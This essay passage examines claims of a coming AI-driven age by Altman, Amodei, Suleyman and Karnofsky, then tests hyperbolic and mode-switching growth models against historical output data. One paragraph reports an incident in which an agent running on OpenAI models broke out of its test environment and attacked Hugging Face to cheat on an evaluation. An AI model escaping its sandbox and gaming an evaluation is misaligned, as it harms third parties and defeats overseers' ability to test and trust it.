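Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, openly divides history into ages. *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024) lists a stone age, an agricultural age and an industrial age, with an intelligence age next. He sees the driver as deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which improves predictably as developers spend more computing power on it. He thought superintelligence possible within "a few thousand days", which points to the early 2030s. According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, he also warned that unless computing power becomes cheap and plentiful, people may fight wars over AI and it may become a tool for the rich.

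By June 2025 Altman thought the change had begun. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*. The essay describes three feedback loops driving it: AI speeds up research on AI, its profits pay for more data centres, and robots will build more robots. Altman thought a good outcome still depended on solving alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably do what people collectively want, and then on spreading access widely. He gave no growth figures, but described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential does look like that from every point, so no point on it can be singled out as the singularity.

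In July 2026, Sam Altman said on a podcast that the world was now in the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported the remark along with a recent incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, replied that the agent was pursuing a task set by humans, not its own goals, and that OpenAI could still shut it down. Kurzweil's singularity would be an unmistakable break, but Altman's is gradual. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that people can treat each new capability as another sign that the change has arrived, so it is hard to say what observation would prove Altman wrong.

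In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes what could happen if things go well. Very capable AI systems, working in large numbers, would compress decades of progress in biology and other fields into a few years. Laws, bureaucracy and other human factors would hold them back at first, but later only physical limits would. Amodei also sees a direction in history. *Beginning the intelligence age*, a 2026 essay on the Social Science Research Council's site The Immanent Frame, quotes his belief that humanity was already heading towards democracy and Enlightenment values, "if not inevitably", and that AI only gets it there sooner. He offers no historical growth series, and his figure of 20% annual growth for poor countries is a dream scenario. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) deals with the dangers. Like Comte, Amodei models the history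 of the species on the growth of one person, treating powerful AI as a rite of passage that humanity cannot avoid but could fail.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's AI division, is closer to Kurzweil. Fisher and Severini read his book *The Coming Wave* (2023) as arguing that exponential progress in computer hardware is part of a wider pattern that will continue and become almost impossible to control. Suleyman sometimes explains this pattern as a property of technology itself, and sometimes by demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and chief executives. Governments can change incentives, but they could do little about a tendency built into technology. His argument that the world must find ways to contain the new wave therefore makes sense only if the second explanation is at least partly right.

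In his 2021 blog series Most Important Century, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at roughly two in three. He relies on a feedback loop in which more ideas produce more output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. AI systems that can do research would take the place of the extra people. Of the five writers, he makes the most careful use of the long-run record of world output.

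Even writers who borrow from Hegel can see a new stage of history as neither necessarily good nor predetermined. The Foundation for American Innovation's blog post *Does History Have an "End"?* (2024) calls transformative AI a possible start to "the next stage of history" and argues that it could either repair modern society or break it up further. The post says history has a goal only because people can reason about the future and build it deliberately.

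### Inevitable arrival and uncertain outcome

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists", and divide them into strong and weak. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable. The archetype is the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that nobody could yet predict which technical process would bring about the singularity, and that this did not matter. Ten years later he named three mechanisms: accelerating progress, machines that design better machines, and competition, since letting a rival get there first would be too risky. Weak transformationalists consider the change probable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2009 that it would happen if current trends continued and superintelligence proved feasible, but that neither was guaranteed.

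They argue that the two groups inherit the same assumptions. Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and relied on surveys of experts instead. But singularity thinking was common among those experts, so the surveys may have reintroduced it and made it seem scientific. Only 31% of the people approached for one survey replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. Bostrom and his co-author acknowledged that people who find the subject important are more likely to answer.

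These numbers are a good reason to distrust the surveys, but they are much weaker evidence about why the respondents believed what they did. A person can attend a conference on AI and reach a forecast by some other route. For example, Trammell and Korinek derived much faster growth from assumptions about production, without a law of accelerating change. The mechanisms that Altman and Suleyman use do resemble Vinge's, but they could be correct regardless of who thought of them first.

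The division into strong and weak also hides a difference within single texts. Altman treats the arrival of superintelligence as more or less settled, but its benefits as conditional on alignment and wide access. Amodei takes much the same view, as does Suleyman, who thinks the wave of new technology is coming and hopes to limit the damage. These writers are only partly determinists, because they leave people very little choice about whether to enter the next age but some choice about how to live through it.

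Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) argue in *Creating certainty where there is none* that treating AI's future as inevitable removes a decision from democratic politics. They read 31 texts on AI, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release: 13 by enthusiasts, 10 by people who fear catastrophe, 5 by critics of both, and 3 with mixed views. Enthusiasts and pessimists alike wrote as if time ran in a straight line towards a necessary end, and their claims of urgency left no time for slow public deliberation. The researchers chose the texts themselves, so the counts don't show how common this attitude is. Their technical case against fast timelines rests on the limits of models from 2023 and 2024 and is now badly out of date.

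One of their examples suggests that they overstate how deterministic the pessimists are. They quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that if we go ahead, everyone will die, which is a conditional claim meant to persuade people not to go ahead. The criticism applies better to developers who call AI inevitable while building it. Fisher and Severini observe that if enough powerful competitors believe AI is coming whatever they do, each will race to be first, which will help make the belief true.

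### Why the resemblance does not settle the question

Nyirkos compared older theories of history with transhumanism, the movement that hopes to improve human beings radically through technology, and found five points in common. Both hold that time runs in one direction, that it falls into distinct epochs, and that a single cause explains all of history. That cause was the Trinity for Joachim, economic conditions for Marx and information for the transhumanists. Both also hold that the last age is near, but far enough away for people to prepare, and that it will bring fulfilment rather than be just another period. Nyirkos also reduces Kurzweil's six epochs to Joachim's three, as a prehistory, a transition and a spiritual final age. This part of the comparison is weak, because anyone can sort a series of six into a beginning, a middle and an end.

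His more original point is that writers who expect technology to change everything describe a political future much like the present, with tolerance, democratic values and markets. He compares it to a society that Alexis de Tocqueville described in the nineteenth century, which was always in motion but never really changed. *Beginning the intelligence age* adds that a new age needs a past that prepared for it. Altman thanks earlier generations for building the "scaffolding" of progress, which treats their whole society as an early step toward machine intelligence. The Immanent Frame draws a parallel with Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, who expected his science to take over the role of religion.

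Such parallels help to explain why these stories appeal to people, but they are not evidence that the stories are false. Nyirkos takes the transhumanists' failure to escape old patterns of thought as a sign that they are unlikely to create a new world, but this does not follow. Doctors divide many cancers into ordered stages, with a cause, a direction and an end point, and sometimes tell a patient that the last stage is close. This scheme has the same parts as Joachim's, and it is useful because doctors have followed many patients through the stages. The problem with Joachim's scheme is the evidence for it. An AI narrative should likewise be judged by its mechanism and its data.

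Critics' better argument from the past is that people have often announced a new age for a particular date and been wrong. Joachim's followers expected theirs in 1260, and Adams expected his in 1921. This is a fair reason to distrust exact dates and claims of inevitability, but a weaker reason to dismiss every forecast of a new age, since someone who announced one in Britain in 1800 would have been right. Joachim's followers and Adams also got their dates from arithmetic about generations and phases, with no working account of what would cause the change. Nyirkos notes that Kurzweil was still giving 2045 as his date in 2024, although critics suspect that such dates always recede.

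Doctors can study thousands of patients, but there is only one history to study, so the long-run growth record is among the few independent checks on these texts. It is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

| Writer | The next stage | What drives it | Growth data offered | What a growth test can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Inevitable | Feedback from one method to the next | Computing speed, milestones, US output and productivity | His forecast of growth doubling each decade, but not the six epochs |
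| Altman | Already begun, with benefits conditional | Deep learning, then AI and robots that build more of themselves | None | Very little, since he gives no rate of growth |
| Amodei | Unavoidable, with a good outcome conditional | Very capable AI at large scale | No historical series | His hopes for poor countries, but only in the future |
| Suleyman | Inevitable, with some hope of containment | Technology itself, or demand and competition | Trends in hardware, not output | Very little |
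| Karnofsky | Probable this century | Feedback between ideas and output | Long-run world output | The historical support, but not the mechanism |

Altman and Suleyman do not derive their forecasts from the history of the world economy between the invention of farming and 2000, so they could be right or wrong whatever the economy did in that period. The failure of Kurzweil's growth forecast counts against his claim that a single law covers both computing and the economy, but it does not show that AI will not reach human level by 2029.

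In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky called the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. He wrote that if better data ruled that pattern out, he would need a new extrapolation, perhaps one based on sudden jumps between growth modes, as in Hanson's forecast. He thought this would weaken his overall case only somewhat, because standard economic models imply explosive growth once machines can do both research and production.

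Karnofsky also uses history to answer critics who say that growth has been constant for so long that anyone who forecasts a break must meet a very high burden of proof. If growth has sped up before, whether smoothly or in jumps, then the constant growth is recent and the burden is lighter. He treats either pattern as enough, though he thinks smooth acceleration would help his case more.

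## Growth that accelerates smoothly: the hyperbolic model

The smooth acceleration that Karnofsky thinks would help his case most fits into a single equation, the hyperbolic model:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is output, s is a constant, and B is the scale effect, which sets how strongly size raises the growth rate. If B is 0, size doesn't affect the growth rate, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. If B is 0.5, it has to quadruple in size to double its growth rate.

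### How the equation reaches infinity

The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow y^(−B), a quantity that shrinks as output grows. Each year it shrinks by a fraction equal to B times the growth rate, and the growth rate is s × y^B. The two powers of y cancel, so y^(−B) falls by the same amount, s × B, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, and y^(−B) reaches zero only when y is infinite. The time until then is:

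years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

In the model, the time left until output becomes infinite is proportional to y^(−B). A doubling of output multiplies that time by 2^(−B), so it uses up a fraction 1 − 2^(−B) of it. If the doubling took T years, output becomes infinite T / (1 − 2^(−B)) years after the doubling began.

David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, put gross world product at $36.8 trillion in 2000 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 prices, so it doubled in 19 years. If B is 1, that doubling took half the time between 2000 and the date when output becomes infinite, which is therefore 2038. If B is 0.55, roughly what he estimated from the long record, 2^(−B) is about 0.68, so the doubling took only 32% of the time and the date is 2060. In that case, the doublings after 2019 would take about 13 years, then 9, then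 6.

Growth during those 19 years did not follow the equation. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should have risen from 3.0% in 2000 to 4.4% in 2019, but in Roodman's series output grew by 2.9% in 2019. Starting from that rate, the formula gives about 63 years until output becomes infinite, which moves the date to the early 2080s. If growth stops accelerating altogether, the number of years left stays constant, so the date of infinity moves a year later every year.

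### A date for infinite population

In 1960 three engineers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted this equation to world population. Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth, because animals compete for food and space. The engineers argued that people are different because they can communicate and work together against nature, and a larger population may do this better. Using about two dozen estimates going back to the time of Christ, they found that B was almost exactly 1, which makes world population roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The title of their paper in *Science* gave the date of doomsday as Friday, 13 November 2026.

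The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The engineers took the fit more seriously, and calculated that Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. This is good evidence that population had long followed the curve, but not that it would continue to.

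For a while, population grew even faster than the formula predicted. In 1975 the formula gave 3.6 billion people, and there were about 4.1 billion. In 1987 *Science* published an article by the cybernetics scholar Stuart Umpleby called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, counts population as ahead even in 1994, halfway to the date. After that, the formula's figures became much too high. It gave about 7 billion people for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion, and about 25 billion for 2019, when there were 7.6 billion. On 13 November 2026, when the formula gives infinity, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to United Nations projections.

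The main reason is the demographic transition. Women had almost five children each on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. The 1960 paper said that stabilising the population would require cutting the birth rate by about half. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that the 1960 paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected social or biological limits to regulate population as a thermostat regulates temperature. The 1960 paper did propose such a control, but one that people would have to set up deliberately and with extraordinary difficulty. Instead, birth rates fell in most countries without anyone designing a worldwide system.

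The same exercise with output failed even sooner. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fitted a hyperbolic curve, equivalent to a B of 0.5, to Maddison's estimates of world GDP from the year 1 to 1973. The curve becomes infinite on 23 July 2005, a date von Foerster's team could have announced as an "economic doomsday" if they had had those figures. For 2000, it gives output of more than $500 trillion, while actual output was about $37 trillion.

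### More people, more ideas

The engineers' formula fitted the data, but they had only a loose idea of why. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) derived it from two assumptions about how people live and invent. One is that the world is Malthusian, meaning that technology determines how many people it can support, so population grows only as fast as technology allows.

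The other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Ideas are also non-rival, so any number of people can use one at the same time. A better plough takes no more work to invent for a million farmers than for ten. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, each of which benefits everyone, so technology improves twice as fast. Together, the two assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1.

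In Kremer's simplest fit to estimates going back a million years, each additional billion people adds about half a percentage point to annual population growth. For 1800, with 900 million people, the fit gives growth of 0.47% a year, compared with 0.58% in his data. For 1960, with 3 billion, it gives 1.6%, compared with 2.0%. For 1980, with 4.5 billion, it gives 2.3%, but actual growth had slowed to 1.8%.

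Kremer then estimated B from the data. Using population up to 1980, he got 1.03 (standard error 0.08). Using population only up to 1960, before the demographic transition could affect the figures, he got 1.22 (standard error 0.11). Both estimates gave long periods more weight than short ones, and without that weighting they changed to 1.43 and 0.91. He advised caution with these estimates, because a wide range of values fits the data almost equally well. They do show that B is well above zero, so population growth was not exponential.

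A series in which population and its growth rate both rise cannot show which causes the other. Kremer therefore looked for places that had developed separately. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the regions ranked in technology in the order of their land area. Eurasia and Africa were ahead, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked boomerangs and had forgotten how to make bone needles, and last Flinders Island, whose inhabitants had died out.

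If land area had no effect, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24. That is suggestive, but the sample is tiny, and a large landmass also has more species to domesticate and more varied climates. The ranking cannot separate these advantages from the effect of a larger population. Kremer's model did less well at precise predictions. When he set it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure.

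In the full version of Kremer's model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise. Richer parents then have fewer children, and population growth slows. This weakens the link from output to population that the feedback depends on, so Kremer did not expect population to become infinite.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

Kremer treated each gap between predicted and actual growth as a separate error. In an economy with feedback, errors do not stay separate. A plague that shrinks the economy in one century also leaves fewer people to have ideas in the next. Roodman, who was then Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built such shocks into the equation itself. In his version, output changes at every moment for three reasons:

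- Reinvestment adds s × y^(1+B), as in the basic equation.
- Depreciation removes a constant fraction of output, which turned out to be tiny.
- A random shock pushes output up or down, and its typical size increases with the size of the economy.

The model therefore gives a range of possible histories from any starting point, some of which reach infinity much earlier than others. On simulated data with a known B, his method gave estimates with less than half the spread of those from Kremer's method. The table shows his results from fitting the model to different series.

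| Series | B | Median year of infinity, starting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| GWP since 10,000 BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP since 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP since 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 |
| GWP per person | 1.70 | 2028 |
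| GDP per person in France | 0.95 | 2065 |

He mildly preferred the first row, which has a standard error of 0.05 for B and about eight years for the date. Its data start after the development of language, which may have changed how people accumulate ideas, and include only one figure per decade for recent times, because yearly fluctuations probably make B look too low. In this fit, most of the history since 10,000 BC lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, so the simple equation describes the broad shape of the record well. In every row, the data clearly favoured an accelerating model over exponential growth, though much less strongly for France.

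The forecast depends heavily on whether the model is fitted to population or GWP. B is almost the same for both, but the fall in birth rates pushes the median date for population back to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Roodman's B for population is about half of Kremer's 1.03. Roodman used a different method and had data up to 2019, which include several more decades of slowing population growth.

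His dates changed little when he allowed for errors in the early figures. To test whether it mattered if all the figures were wrong in the same direction, he shifted every estimate up or down together according to its uncertainty, by a factor of about 2.7 for the earliest. The median moved only to 2043 or 2050. This test does not address the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection that the premodern figures are too unreliable to reveal the pattern of growth at all.

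Some of the model's results are hard to take literally. Starting from GWP in 2019, it puts the probability of never reaching infinity at about 1 in 10^69, but that assumes the equation is correct, and the chance that it is wrong is far larger. When the model is fitted to all the data since 1 million BC and started from the tiny output of that time, it gives a 98% chance that the economy never takes off. In one set of 99 simulated histories, only one did. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been that lucky, since only a species that succeeded could be around to study the question. His other explanation is that the model leaves out too much, which he thinks is certainly true, whatever part luck played.

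### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman does not expect infinite output. He builds on the physicists Johansen and Sornette's argument that a model reaches infinity when it is applied beyond the conditions it was made for, because something once small enough to ignore has become important. Their earlier paper, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted similar curves to population and output, and both reached infinity in about 2052, give or take ten years. They took the date to mark a change of regime, and the peak in population growth in about 1970 as evidence that the change had already begun.

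He suggests that his model ignores three things. Real economies take time to invest and to spread new ideas, but the equation lets every gain feed back instantly. People would also change how much they save and invest as growth sped up, while the model keeps these choices fixed. And production needs energy and materials, whose supply is limited. Including the delays would rule out infinite output but still allow output to become enormous. Limited resources could reverse growth. In one of his simulations, an economy heading for infinite output depletes its natural resources and collapses instead.

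The instability comes from the structure of growth models. The standard model, in use since the 1950s, assumes that population and technology grow at constant rates, which leads to steady output growth. Roodman dropped that assumption and let output affect every input, including technology. Steady positive growth then becomes practically impossible, and the economy either shrinks or accelerates. He ran two simulations, starting technology, capital and skills at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy barely changed for a very long time and then took off around 1800, while the second never escaped poverty.

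He therefore thinks steady modern growth needs explaining more than past acceleration does. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at about the same rate, which counts against the explanation economists sometimes give, that steady population growth produces steady economic growth. Without a convincing explanation, he finds it hard to rule out that steady growth is a temporary departure from the long acceleration. He concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than the past two centuries suggest. He thinks it could collapse or grow enormously, and that AI is the most plausible cause of such growth.

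This conclusion is easier to defend than a date, but it is much less useful to a forecaster, who cannot tell from it which way the economy will go, or when. The two centuries of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies are also evidence, even if nobody can fully explain them. They could mean that the models leave out something that stabilises growth.

### Where the model fails

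Roodman tested his model by checking where each GWP figure falls within the range that the model predicts from the figure before it. If the model were right, the positions would vary at random. Instead, they rise steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913, as the Industrial Revolution spread, and fall with every observation from 1960 on. The pattern became stronger when he repeated the test using only data from before each observation. Growth was faster than the model predicted in the first century of industrialisation and has been slower than predicted since 1960.

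The size of the model's errors is easier to see in growth rates. For each period, the table gives the approximate growth that his preferred parameters imply, starting from the actual level of GWP.

| Period | Growth implied by the model, % a year | Actual growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1960 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1960–1980 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
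| 1980–2000 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 2000–2019 | 6.0 | 3.7 |

From 1870 to 1913, growth was three times as fast as the model implies. With these parameters, growth falls short of the model only after 1980, partly because they already take the slow recent decades into account. For an economy the size of 2019's, the model implies growth of more than 6% a year, but output grew by 2.9%. The fitted model reaches infinity in 2047, while the simple calculation from the latest doubling gives 2060, because the fitted model assumes an economy already growing about twice as fast as the real one.

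The predicted date of infinite output has also moved later as new data have come in. The curve fitted to output up to 1973 reached infinity in 2005, 32 years after its last observation. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median date was 2031, 31 years ahead. With data to 2019 it is 2047, 28 years ahead. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the predicted date has stayed about thirty years ahead for almost half a century. Under the equation, the date should move later when growth stops accelerating.

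The model fits income per person much worse than total output. Income per person hardly changed for thousands of years and then rose quickly, and the model can reproduce this only with a very high B, 1.7 for the world. With feedback that strong, income per person in the typical simulated history starting in 10,000 BC becomes infinite before 6600 BC. Part of the problem is that the model has only one variable, while a Malthusian economy needs at least two, because population growth holds income down. The good fit for total output therefore comes largely from population, which supplied most of the growth before 1820.

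### Acceleration without stages

A hyperbolic growth curve has no point that marks the start of a new age. With B at 0.55, each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before, whether in the Bronze Age or the twentieth century. Roodman plots GWP on a chart in which both axes are logarithmic and time counts down to 2050. The points lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as "gentle undulations".

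The hyperbolic model conflicts with a stage theory, although both predict faster growth. Its cause of acceleration operates all the time and does not move the world from one period to the next. In this model, AI could restore a feedback that has weakened since birth rates fell, but it would not open a third age. Altman's remark that progress is one smooth curve fits the model much better than his list of ages does.

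The model also undermines the usual search for what started each age. In the simulation that took off around 1800, the same feedback had been at work from the beginning, but its effects had been too small to notice. A historian living in that economy who looked for the invention or institution that began its industrial revolution would surely find several candidates, even though nothing special happened in 1800.

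The evidence against stages is weaker than the straight line suggests, because large departures look small on logarithmic scales. Kremer tested for a break in population growth at 1800 and found none in his full series, but found one when he ended the series in 1960. He thought it plausible that research had become more productive around 1800. The errors in Roodman's model also come in long runs, with growth well above the curve for more than a century and then below it for decades. Independent shocks around a smooth trend would rarely produce this pattern. It is closer to what we would expect if growth had jumped to a new rate during the Industrial Revolution and stayed there.

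## Growth that jumps between modes: Hanson's model and explanations of the escape from stagnation

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a model in which growth jumps to a new rate and stays there. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes two million years of world output as a few growth modes, each with a constant doubling time. He revised the paper several times. The revision of 3 May 2000 contains the doubling times, the average errors and a test on data up to 1900. The abstract of a later version words the forecast more cautiously.

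### Two million years in a few curves

Hanson started from DeLong's series for world output, which converts old population estimates into output by assuming a simple link between population growth and income. He replaced DeLong's figures for years before 10,000 BC with two newer estimates, ten thousand people at about two million BC and half a million at about 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

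Hanson's first model adds four exponential curves, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast curve that starts tiny has no visible effect for a long time, then overtakes the others and sets the growth rate of the total. The average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. With only three curves, the fit was visibly much worse. But one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no recognisable kind of economy. Hanson thought it was there only because a plain sum cannot make the move from farming to industry slow enough.

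His second model has three curves and an extra parameter, a, for each transition:

combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old economy and y the new one. If a is 1, total output is their sum. If a is very large, total output is the larger of the two, so growth switches at once to the new rate. As a falls towards 0, the transition becomes slower. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula.

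| Mode | Doubling time, four curves | Doubling time, three modes | New economy overtakes the old, three modes | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | | |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% | | |

The growth rate of the combined economy is a weighted average of the two separate rates, and the parameter a sets how fast the weights shift. The weight on farming took about 2,400 years to rise from a tenth to nine tenths, which is less than three of farming's doubling times. The same rise takes industry about 430 years, or nearly seventy of its doubling times. Hanson explains the difference by saying that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming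 in return. Because the shift to industry is still under way in the model, the world has not yet reached the 6.3-year doubling time, which corresponds to growth of between 11% and 12% a year.

Both models have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola needs at most three, so they were bound to fit better. A comment on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complains that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, had no systematic way of measuring how well a model fits. The evidence for the earliest mode, hunting, is also very thin. Hunting covers more than 99% of the two million years, but only two of the 54 data points are earlier than 10,000 BC. The genetic study that Hanson relied on here concluded only that it could not reject exponential growth.

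### The forecast of a doubling in weeks

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next transition will be like the earlier ones. In the three-mode model, the move from hunting to farming shortened the doubling time about 246-fold, and the move from farming to industry shortened it about 144-fold. For a third case he went back to the time before humans. The size of the largest animal brain doubled roughly every 34 million years, so the start of the hunting mode brought a 152-fold change. Dividing 6.3 years by each of these ratios gives the next doubling time:

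- 1.3 weeks, if the change is like that from hunting to farming
- 2.1 weeks, if it is like that from brain growth to hunting
- 2.3 weeks, if it is like that from farming to industry

He estimated the date in a similar way. The farming and hunting modes lasted roughly 7.6 and 8.9 doublings. Counting the same numbers of 6.3-year doublings from 2020 gives 2067 and 2075, and brain growth, which went through 16 doublings, gives 2120. Measured by growth in total output instead, the industrial mode had already outlasted both earlier economic modes, and the transition would have been due in 1976 or 1996.

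Hanson called the estimate of about two weeks "remarkably precise", but three similar ratios are very little evidence, and one of them compares an economy with animal brains. Without that ratio, two transitions remain. The four-curve model fits the same data almost as well and gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, because it counts the unexplained 58-year curve as a mode. The forecast of weeks therefore depends on Hanson's decision to treat industry as one long, slow transition.

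Hanson's forecast has also varied over time. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message posted in June 1998, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the abstract of the later version of his paper, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days. In 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he gave a range of a week to a month, reasoning that growth would speed up between 60- and 250-fold from a doubling time of 15 years. That arithmetic actually gives three weeks to three months. A starting doubling time of 6.3 years would give a week to a month. Crawford expects growth in the fourth age to be much slower than Hanson's doubling in weeks or months.

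*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to a more recent statement of his view, argues that we cannot tell whether the trend in economic eras applies to a new event until we work out how that event would unfold, and by then the trend adds little. One commenter objected that the post offered no other basis for estimating rates. The post is right that two transitions cannot establish a law, and in Popper's terms the shrinking doubling times are a trend. But the transitions are still evidence against the view that growth can never jump. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reaches roughly this weaker conclusion. It argues that even someone who distrusts every specific model should give explosive growth some probability, because growth has sped up so much over history.

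Hanson also made the forecast conditional. His blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* introduces it with "what if" questions about whether the next transition will be as sharp as earlier ones, whether it will shorten the doubling time by a similar factor, and whether the modes will last for similar numbers of doublings. If the answer to all three is yes, he expects the new mode to last only a year or so before something else replaces it. Roodman points out that a continuing series of such modes would lead to a singularity even though each mode is exponential. With eight doublings in each mode and each mode 150 times as fast as the last, infinitely many modes would fit into about four months. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an infinite series, and expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

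### Two checks on the industrial mode

Hanson tested both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and using them to predict twentieth-century growth. The four-curve model predicted that world output would grow 35-fold, and in DeLong's series it grew 37-fold. The three-mode model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in about 2060 instead of 2020. Even so, its estimate of the new doubling time was already 6.4 years, so Hanson concluded that estimates of growth rates were more reliable than estimates of timing. He still preferred the three-mode model.

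The 35-fold prediction is impressive, but it was not a true forecast, because Hanson decided how many curves to use after seeing the whole twentieth century. The result also depends on the data series. In the series Roodman uses, which relies on Maddison for modern times, output grew only about eighteenfold over the century. Much of the difference arises because DeLong's preferred series adds an allowance for new goods, which ordinary price indexes miss. A model fitted to Maddison's pre-1900 figures would have made a different prediction, and the match with DeLong's series does not show how accurate that prediction would have been.

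The years since 2000 are a fairer test, because Hanson could not have seen them. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019 in Roodman's series. Adding about 0.7% a year for new goods, the twentieth-century rate, makes the growth about 2.3-fold. Hanson's four curves imply 2.4-fold growth, which is close. The three-mode model implies 2.7-fold growth, with the annual rate passing 5% on its way to more than 11%. World growth has shown no sign of this acceleration. It averaged 2.8% a year from 2000 to 2018, according to HumanProgress, a rate that would double output in about 25 years.

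The 6.3-year doubling time is therefore probably much too short. If the industrial mode doubles output every 19 years, as it did from 2000 to 2019, growth sped up 48-fold from farming to industry, not 144-fold. The two economic transitions alone would then imply that the next mode doubles output every one to five months. The forecast dates would change much more, since the 7.6 and 8.9 doublings that gave 2067 and 2075 would, starting from 2020, end in the 2160s and the 2180s.

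### From farms to factories

Hanson's equations date the transitions but do not explain them. He noticed that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. This weakly suggested to him that the industrial mode was a faster way of creating and spreading knowledge, which existed on a small scale long before it affected total growth. Taken literally, his curves imply that a farming economy had always existed. But if farming doubles every 909 years, projecting back from the millions of farmers of about 5000 BC gives a single person in about 25,000 BC, and a fraction of a person before that. Hanson suggested instead that each mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

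Other economists have tried to derive such a threshold. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, assumed that people can produce the same good in two ways (Gary Hansen is a different economist from Robin Hanson):

- Farm output = γM^t × K^φ × N^μ × L^(1−φ−μ)
- Factory output = γS^t × K^θ × N^(1−θ)

K is capital, N is labour and L is land. The exponents measure how much each input matters, and each period t lasts about 35 years. Productivity rises each period by a factor of γM on farms and γS in factories. Farms need land, whose supply is fixed, while factories need only labour and capital, which can grow.

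At first factories are too unproductive to be worth running. A firm opens one only when

γS^t > (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

The left side is factory productivity. The right side combines the wage, w, and the cost of renting capital, r, and measures how expensive the factory's inputs are. While farms are the only producers, the economy is Malthusian, so w, r and therefore the right side stay constant. Factory productivity grows in every period, so it must eventually exceed the right side. If factories start out four times too expensive and their productivity rises by 0.2% a year, the switch comes after about 700 years, or about 350 years if productivity rises by 0.4% a year.

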